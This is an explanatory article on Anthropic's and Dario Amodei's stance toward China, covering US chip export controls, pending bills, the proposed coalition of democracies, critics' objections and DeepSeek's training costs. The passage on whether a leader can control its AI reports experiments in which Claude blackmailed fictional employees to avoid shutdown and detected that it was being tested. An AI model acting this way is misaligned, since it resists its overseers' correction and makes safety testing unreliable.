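# Anthropic's leaders on China: restricting chips while seeking cooperation on AI safety

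## The company, the chips and the statements in question

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that develops the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and several other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since 2024, Dario Amodei and the company have argued that the United States and other democracies must stay ahead of China in AI, mainly by denying it the most advanced computer chips. They have also said that safety research should spread to other developers, that they welcome talks with Chinese experts and, since September 2026, that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation.

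Amodei trained as a physicist. He worked for about a year at the Californian laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company, then at Google, and later led research at OpenAI. Anthropic makes money from Claude. Individuals subscribe to a chat assistant, programmers pay for a coding tool, and businesses pay according to how much text the models process and generate. The company therefore competes with the Chinese developers it wants Washington to restrict, and it stands to gain if they fall behind.

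Much of Anthropic's position rests on Amodei's forecast of what he calls "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects systems that match or beat the best human experts at most intellectual work and run in very large numbers at once. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that such systems were likely if the trends of the past decade held for only another year or two.

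### Some terms

*Compute* is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and every answer the model then gives a customer requires more compute. Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute and data, a pattern known as the scaling laws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, therefore treats compute as the most important ingredient of AI development.

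A *frontier model* is one of the most generally capable models at a given time. Claude Mythos Preview was one in April 2026, when Anthropic released it to a small group of partners. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. The same skill would also help an attacker find bugs to exploit, which is one reason governments have begun to treat such models as a security matter.

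A model's parameters, or "weights", are the numbers that store what it learned in training. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and alter it. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example. Claude is a closed model, so customers send it requests over the internet and never hold the weights. The difference matters for safety because a user who holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy.

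*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might ask the stronger model a million questions, collect the answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission.

*Safety research* is work on making AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse, and on measuring their dangers. An example is testing how often a model will help someone who is trying to make a biological weapon. *Capability research* makes systems more able or cheaper to build, for instance by finding a training method that reaches the same skill with half the compute. The two overlap in places. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in one respect and also a better product.

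### What the United States controls

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. For AI, the American rules mainly cover advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, with AMD a distant second. The equipment includes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Some of the most important equipment comes from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so the United States depends partly on allied governments to keep similar rules. American law also covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which is why a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence.

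The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it issue final rules without first inviting public comment. The rules have changed often. An exporter applies to the bureau for a licence to ship a controlled chip. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau refuses unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application without that presumption but may still refuse.

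To decide which chips count as advanced, the bureau uses a measure called total processing performance. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on, and takes the highest result:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, and Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

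### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration imposed the first broad controls, restricting sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips. The chip rule covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that had the same processing power but exchanged data more slowly.

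A second round of rules in October 2023 dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. In December 2024 the administration added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor to supply it with data, and on more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also restricted sales to about 140 more companies.

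The AI Diffusion rule, the widest of the rules, came in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and approved data centres, according to a summary at the time by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It was also the first rule to control the weights of closed models, starting with those trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

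The new administration first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. That summer it agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD could sell it the MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

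The rule that carried this out took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance and whose memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X passes by a hair and Blackwell chips do not. The conditions are demanding:

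- The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay in their orders, and that sales to China will not take factory capacity away from chips for the American market.
- Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s at home, the ceiling would be 500,000.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are what the application describes.
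- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that a barred party cannot simply rent the chips over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. In a bureau press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the loosening, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

The more lenient treatment covers only chips that leave from the United States. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that shipments to China from a third country still meet a presumption of denial. On 14 January the president also put a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so those bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, and the duty is due when they enter. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this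 route lets the government collect its share as an import duty.

On 31 May 2026, the bureau tightened controls somewhat by issuing guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though how much it changed is disputed. A bureau spokesperson told reporters that the guidance only clarified a licence requirement in place since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without a licence, "very likely at scale". *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, a Reuters report in The Standard, traces the loophole to the May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule. If McGuire is right, buyers bypassed the licence requirement for a year. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

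As of early December 2026, the H200 and weaker chips may be sold to China if the bureau approves the particular sale. Sales of Blackwell chips to China face a presumption of denial, as do sales of any controlled AI chip to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia has nonetheless stopped selling the H200 under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it took $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

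Some chips also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), he attributed this to a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build them into computers.

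### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law, where an agency could not undo them by issuing a new rule. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century. The related Chip Security Act and MATCH Act were part of the same push. Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

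On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, approved the addition of all three to the final defence bill. His was the last consent that the sponsors needed, Faisal reports, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The bills would do the following:

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
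| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron; gives allied governments 150 days to align their own rules |

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would require them to ask for American permission. None of the three was law on 4 December, and Congress had yet to release the combined text. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

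### The documents

Nine texts, published over about two years, set out what Amodei and Anthropic have said about China:

- **October 2024:** *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay in which Amodei proposes an "entente" of democracies.
- **January 2025:** an opinion article on AI and China by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, in *The Wall Street Journal*.
- **January 2025:** *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei's essay on the Chinese developer's new models.
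- **September 2025:** Anthropic's rule refusing service to Chinese-controlled companies.
- **January 2026:** *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on the dangers of powerful AI.
- **May 2026:** *2028*, the paper in which Anthropic sketches two outcomes of the competition with China.
- **June 2026:** *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei calls for binding regulation of frontier models.
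- **September 2026:** the first essay on "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast AI abilities advance so that safety work can keep up.
- **November 2026:** the second essay on pacing.

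## The "entente": a coalition of democracies that stays ahead in AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is hopeful about AI's effects on medicine and poverty but much less so about its effects on international politics. He expects AI to improve health almost automatically, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace, because both sides of a conflict can use it. It may even help autocrats more, by improving their propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and his "current guess" at how they can get it is an "entente strategy".

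### How the plan of 2024 works

In Amodei's "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies first builds a lead in AI by securing its own supply of chips, training larger models as fast as it can, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth, for countries that support the coalition's effort to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the holdouts become more isolated. Amodei hopes that eventually even the worst adversaries will do better by giving up the competition than by facing a stronger opponent.

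He compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme under which the United States gave other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons with it. The precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. A coalition that supplies chips would face the same difficulty, since it could stop further deliveries but could not take back the chips it had already delivered.

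If everything works, Amodei writes, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up, when many in the West agreed with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei hopes democracies' lead in AI would also change politics inside autocracies. Democracies could supply AI services that censors can't block, and dissidents could carry an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. He warns that this will be very difficult.

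*Entente* is French for "understanding". Historians use the word for the 1904 agreement between Britain and France and for the grouping with Russia that followed, which fought Germany in the First World War. In a footnote, Amodei takes the term from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute that advises the government, and says that the paper lays out roughly the same strategy.

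RAND does not appear to have published a paper with that title since, and the work it has published takes other approaches. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies and recommends steps that make sense whichever one Washington chooses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something close to the opposite of an entente. It recommends that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

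### What changed by June 2026

Amodei returned to the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where the coalition has working rules and looks more like an institution.

| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Secure the coalition's supply; block or delay adversaries' access | Share chips and equipment freely among members; deny them to adversaries jointly |
| Speed | "Scaling quickly" | No mention of scaling quickly |
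| Safety | No common rules | Compatible national rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks |
| Defence | Robust military superiority | Mutual defence, with enough joint production of drones, cyberdefences and classified compute |
| Repression | Expected to weaken as free information spreads | Members must reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards |
| Membership | Countries that support the promotion of democracy | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards |
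| Hoped-for result | "Eternal 1991" | The whole world joins, or members outcompete the rest |

Members would also harmonise their approval of new medicines and help one another if AI causes mass unemployment.

The word "entente" is gone, and it would no longer fit, because political scientists use it for a looser tie than an alliance. *Entente versus Alliance* explains that partners in an entente leave military support possible without promising it, which helps them deter an enemy without being drawn into each other's wars. Mutual defence removes that flexibility, so if an adversary's AI attacked Japan's power grid, the other members would be expected to respond.

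For critics worried about safety, the important omission is the phrase "scaling quickly". In the same essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of frontier models and for government to have the power to block their release, and a coalition with such rules might well move more slowly than it otherwise could. But he doesn't say he has changed his mind about speed, and he still wants members to ensure sufficient AI research for defence. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* stresses the continuity. In its reading, like-minded democracies would still use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

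### Race, dominance and containment

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) treats the entente as a race to build the most powerful AI first, and calls "scaling quickly" code for racing. The 2024 wording invites that reading, but building AI as fast as possible and keeping a lead are different aims. The entente depends on the coalition's lead over its adversaries when powerful AI arrives, and slowing them down can widen that lead. Suppose that democracies would reach powerful AI in 2028 and China in 2029. If export controls delayed China until 2031, the coalition could spend an extra year on safety testing and still arrive two years ahead.

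Permanent dominance is harder to separate from the plan. Amodei asks only for an advantage, "even just a temporary one", but he also hopes that democracies can turn it into a durable one, and his phrase "eternal 1991" suggests permanence. In his defence, he wants dominance for a form of government that any country can adopt, and under the June 2026 version each member keeps full authority over its own affairs. Chinese officials would probably see little difference, since the Communist Party loses either way.

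Containment was the American policy of stopping the Soviet Union from expanding and waiting for it to change. The entente differs in that the rival can join it. But if some regimes refuse, Amodei wants democracies to be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" them.

### The argument in five premises

Amodei does not number his premises. Put together from his essays of October 2024, January 2026 and June 2026, the argument runs as follows:

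1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power.
2. Autocracies that have it will use it to repress their own people, and may use it against other countries.
3. Democracies can gain a lead in it and hold that lead for long enough to matter.
4. The companies and governments in the lead can control the AI they build.
5. Countries outside the coalition will in time prefer to join.

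To support the claim about power, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research and so on. Against a country three years behind, he writes, it could be like Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. Mazarr and Agachi agree that AI will separate strong nations from weak ones, but think it may take longer than some enthusiasts claim. Amodei gives a reason for delay in a footnote to the 2024 essay, where he predicts that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit AI's effects. Ten million virtual engineers would still need factories and test ranges. The longer it takes to turn better models into better weapons, the longer the coalition must stay ahead, and a temporary lead might end before the weapons are ready.

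Amodei makes the fullest case about repression in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that today's autocrats are limited by how inhumane the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that powerful AI would remove that limit. Drones could follow every citizen, and software could read a whole country's messages and list the disloyal. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and a working surveillance state.

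The left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs* replied to that essay in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*. The reply grants that Chinese citizens would suffer, but argues that autocracy is a matter of internal politics and that outsiders should ask whether a country is aggressive. On that measure it considers the United States far worse than China, though it doesn't mention Taiwan. Amodei partly answers this by writing that, even if no country conquered another, several powers could each repress their own people indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This supports keeping powerful AI away from autocrats, but it is a weaker argument for military superiority, for which he would have to show that China threatens other countries. He mentions cyberattacks on Taiwan and the drones that might defend it, but doesn't compare China's record abroad with America's.

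### Holding a lead, and the security dilemma

The coalition's main tool for getting ahead is denying China chips. Amodei also expects a lead to grow, since each generation of AI can help design the next. A country that is slightly ahead when this begins may end up far ahead.

Rivals can see this too, and they might act first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examine a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under it, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. If states did behave this way, the coalition's data centres would become more tempting targets as its lead grew.

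Current Affairs faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", an old idea in international relations. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure of the motive and arms too, and both end up less safe. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defence from preparation for attack, and they have little evidence of what a data centre is for. Amodei's 10 million virtual scientists could switch from medicine to weapons overnight. Similarly, in a RAND model of the race, which RAND warns is simplified, each side has reason to speed up until they design some means of coordination, based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

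The magazine also says the word "entente" recalls 1914, when two armed blocs turned a local crisis into a world war. The Atlantic Council's *Entangling Alliances* (2022) offers some evidence against the comparison. It examined whether today's alliances carry the same risk and concluded that they act as a "safety belt" for world order. However, it covered only standing alliances, not temporary coalitions, so its finding would apply to Amodei's plan only if the coalition became a permanent alliance.

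Amodei comes closest to discussing the security dilemma when he writes about nuclear weapons. He is not sure they would protect a democracy from an autocracy with better AI, because powerful AI might find missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. By the same reasoning, if the coalition's AI might disable China's nuclear forces, Beijing has grounds to fear a first strike, and that is when a security dilemma is most dangerous. Amodei doesn't address this in his replies to objections in *The Adolescence of Technology*, or anywhere in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He does argue that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against AI-armed autocrats, and that a balance of power would still leave people under autocratic rule defenceless. The first point is a good reason for democracies to have strong AI, but neither shows that they would be safer with a wide lead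 than with rough parity.

### Whether the leader can control what it builds

Tegmark's main objection would stand even if democracies could hold a lead forever. He argues that AI is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to control it. Most safety training, he writes, teaches a model not to say bad things rather than not to want them. In 2024, he considered research on controlling systems that combine a language model with memory and other tools extremely primitive.

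Amodei concedes much of this. He describes AI systems as unpredictable and difficult to control. In one laboratory experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and other developers' models often did the same. Testing before release may miss such behaviour because a model can detect that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally to stop it from detecting this, it behaved worse.

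He disagrees with Tegmark about how likely disaster is. In his view, people who think AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. In practice, models have a jumble of humanlike motives rather than the single fixed goal the theory assumes. He expects monitoring, legislation, better training and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings to keep the risk in check.

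That falls well short of the numerical guarantees Tegmark demands before anyone builds or releases AGI. Jet engine makers give such guarantees when they show a failure rate below one in a million per hour. Amodei offers a research programme and reasons for optimism, but no number. He also admits that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard to concentrate on these risks, and scaling quickly would add a national race to the commercial one. His June 2026 proposal for binding tests partly meets the objection, at least inside the coalition.

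Much of the quarrel comes down to two probabilities. A reader who commented on Tegmark's post put it roughly like this, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism | humans keep control of AI) × P(humans keep control of AI)

Suppose, for illustration, that without an entente the chance of lasting authoritarianism is 50 per cent if humans keep control of AI. Someone who gives humans a 90 per cent chance of keeping control will put the risk of lasting authoritarianism at 45 per cent and the risk of losing control at 10 per cent, and will want to stay ahead of the autocrats. Someone who gives humans a 20 per cent chance will put those risks at 10 and 80 per cent, and will want to stop the race. This calculation leaves out the effect of the race itself, which may make losing control more likely by leaving less time for safety work.

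Tegmark replied that even people who fear authoritarianism far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He proposes that the United States and China each press ahead with "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and hold back AGI until it meets safety standards. Each country would do this in its own interest, just as both already set safety standards for drugs and aircraft. The two could then push the rest of the world to follow.

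One reader pointed out that Tegmark had made controllability part of the definition, so his advice amounted to "build AI safely". Another asked what he would recommend if China plainly refused to cooperate. Tegmark's case against racing toward uncontrollable AI is strong if he is right about control. But his alternative also requires evidence that both governments would hold back, and in the discussion he offered only his impression that China's leaders seemed more concerned about extinction than Western leaders.

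### Why outsiders would join

The offer of membership is most attractive to countries that are neither close American allies nor rivals. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a small club of American allies that would certainly include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The club would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, partly because their interests are less closely aligned with Washington's. India is the world's most populous democracy, so a club of democracies would have different members from a club of America's friends. Amodei names no countries, but he would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and admit others as they met the standards. The Indian or Emirati government might well accept some rules in return for chips and protection.

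China's leaders would see the offer differently. In 2024 Amodei asked adversaries to accept a coalition that promotes democracy and gives their dissidents AI tools. In June 2026 he asked them to renounce AI-powered repression. Either concession could cost the Communist Party its hold on power, and new medicines would not make up for that loss. In the January essay he also entertains the view that people can't accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. If so, an autocrat would have nothing to bargain for. By June he treats universal membership in the coalition as an ideal that may be impossible.

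### A member that turns AI on its own citizens

A coalition member could receive half a million chips, and a later government there could use them to transcribe what people say in public and identify those who seem disloyal. Amodei raises this use of AI, and thinks recording public conversations on a huge scale would probably be constitutional even in the United States.

Amodei's 2024 plan has no rule against domestic mass surveillance by member governments. In January 2026 he called it a bright red line, and under the June version a government that did it would clearly be in breach of the conditions of membership. It is less clear what should happen next, because Amodei names nobody to judge the breach and promises members full authority over their own affairs. The other members could stop sending chips and cut off access to closed models, but the chips already delivered would keep working.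 Expulsion might also push the country toward China. The other members would be tempted to ignore the breach, since the coalition is meant to include as many countries as possible.

Overlooking a partner's lack of democracy can be sensible when the purpose is narrow. *Can the United States Navigate a Network of Partnerships* (2024), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, uses the term "entente diplomacy" for working with a country such as Vietnam on one shared problem even if it makes no progress toward multiparty democracy, provided Washington doesn't extend the arrangement to a wider agenda. Amodei's coalition has a much wider agenda, which ties chips to safety rules, defence and civil liberties, so a dispute over surveillance could also disrupt joint work against biological weapons.

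The United States itself would have trouble meeting the entente's conditions. Members must have safeguards similar to those Amodei recommends for America, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data. In June 2026 he was still urging the country to adopt these safeguards.

Anthropic faced this problem itself when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to a company statement reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use", and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government later applied the label, and Anthropic sued.

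The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not rule out mass surveillance in a contract, not that it was planning any. If an American government crossed Amodei's red line, the other members would have little leverage. American companies design most of the chips, and an American agency licenses their export. The Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but under Amodei's plan members would share that equipment freely.

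## The argument for denying China advanced chips

Amodei's coalition of democracies would get much of its lead by denying China chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have shown that this couldn't work. It had released V3, a general-purpose language model, at the end of December, and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, in January. Both came close to leading American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Within days, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

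### Why cheaper training leads to more spending

Amodei starts from three patterns in how AI improves. One is the scaling laws, which he and other Anthropic founders helped document while at OpenAI. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent.

Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Amodei calls these "compute multipliers". A multiplier of two cuts the cost of the $10 million model to $5 million. Most are small, around 1.2, but a few reach 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone multiplied what developers could get from the same compute by about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the total yearly multiplier, including better hardware, was about four.

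A fourfold gain would change his example as follows:

| Training cost | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 32% |
| $10 million | 40% | 52% |
| $100 million | 60% | 72% |

A company that was spending $100 million could now train the same 60 per cent model for $25 million and keep the difference. Amodei expects it to keep spending $100 million or more, because customers will pay so much for the better model. He writes that another tenfold increase in compute may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student. Economists have known of this effect in other goods since at least 1865, when William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using in more places.

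This claim about demand could be wrong. If customers decided that the 60 per cent model was good enough, developers would keep the savings and buy fewer chips. But the claim explains why Amodei thought investors had misread DeepSeek, and why he called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling".

The table also shows why he thinks efficiency gains don't cancel an advantage in chips. A developer with ten times as much compute stays 20 points ahead after a gain, as long as both developers have the new method. DeepSeek had published its techniques, and Amodei expected American laboratories to adopt any they hadn't already discovered. If a Chinese developer kept a fourfold gain to itself, it would make up 12 of the 20 points.

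The remaining pattern is that developers occasionally find a new kind of training to scale up. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly trained models on more and more text from the internet. In 2024 several added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Spending on this stage was still tiny, so an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. For a while, any company with a good base model could afford to compete. Amodei uses this to explain R1, which he thought had been very cheap to make once DeepSeek had V3. He predicted that companies would soon stop being so evenly matched, as they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the second stage, and then billions.

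### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows where the famous cost figure comes from:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The chips were H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and the $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for less than two months for the main part of the training. The total excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the report states. Much of the saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, or about 6 per cent. Amodei praises DeepSeek's engineers for taking this method further than anyone had before and for managing the model's working memory more efficiently.

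He objects to the comparison that many people were making, between V3's $6 million and the billions that American companies spend. The first figure is for a single training run, while the second covers everything a company does. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" to train. His calculation then has three steps:

1. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have been three or four times cheaper.
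2. V3 was not as good as Sonnet. Amodei puts the difference at a factor of two in compute, which he calls generous to DeepSeek.
3. Four times two is eight, so a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be on trend.

If Sonnet cost $45 million, the trend predicts that V3 would cost an eighth of that, or $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost less than $45 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicts. Amodei concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

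He was a little generous to his own side when he counted the time, however. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so the two training runs were about 7 to 10 months apart. The same months appear in his summary that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older". The expected saving is then smaller:

expected saving = 4^(months ÷ 12) × 2

This gives a factor of 4.5 for 7 months and 6.3 for 10. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is on trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper, which is somewhat ahead of the trend. Amodei gave no exact figure for Sonnet's cost, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

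The result also depends heavily on the yearly factor of four, which was a guess. At the rate of 1.68 from 2020, V3 would have been well ahead of trend even if Sonnet had cost only $20 million. In support of a faster rate, Amodei notes that Sonnet outscored the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks and came out 15 months later at about a tenth of the price. The price therefore fell roughly sixfold per year, but this is the price customers paid to use the models, not the cost of training them.

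A comparison with a different American model is less favourable to his argument. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on the better H100 and performed about the same or worse. Meta used 11 times as many hours, and it had released Llama 3.1 only five months before V3. DeepSeek was probably about as efficient as the best American laboratories and much more efficient than at least one. Amodei is right that V3 did not overturn the economics of AI, and he acknowledges that this was the first time a Chinese company had been first to show the next expected fall in cost.

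### Two worlds, with and without millions of chips

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. The figure came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Amodei treated it as credible but unconfirmed. He guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many. V3's training run used about 4 per cent of DeepSeek's reported total. Amodei concluded that chip controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much and were not the main reason for its ingenuity.

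Amodei expected the next stage to be much larger. He wrote that powerful AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips, but China might not, and he described how the world would differ depending on whether it did.

If China got advanced chips, Amodei argues, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. He doubts this balance would be stable. China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and it has a larger industrial base, so equality in AI could lead to Chinese superiority in everything else. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

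In his view, which of these worlds comes about depends mainly on export controls. He calls well-enforced controls "the only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips. That is true only if the controls stop direct sales and China can't get enough chips by smuggling them, using data centres abroad or making its own.

He argues that a country can hide $1 billion of smuggling but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. At about $20,000 a chip, the price implied by DeepSeek's reported stock, a million chips would cost $20 billion. They would also be bulky. He never expected the controls to stop a few tens of thousands of chips from getting through.

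He addressed the other two routes earlier the same month in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They proposed that data centres in such countries should get the chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exported chips and keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. The AI Diffusion rule, which Washington never enforced, included some of these measures, and the Chip Security Act would revive the tracking.

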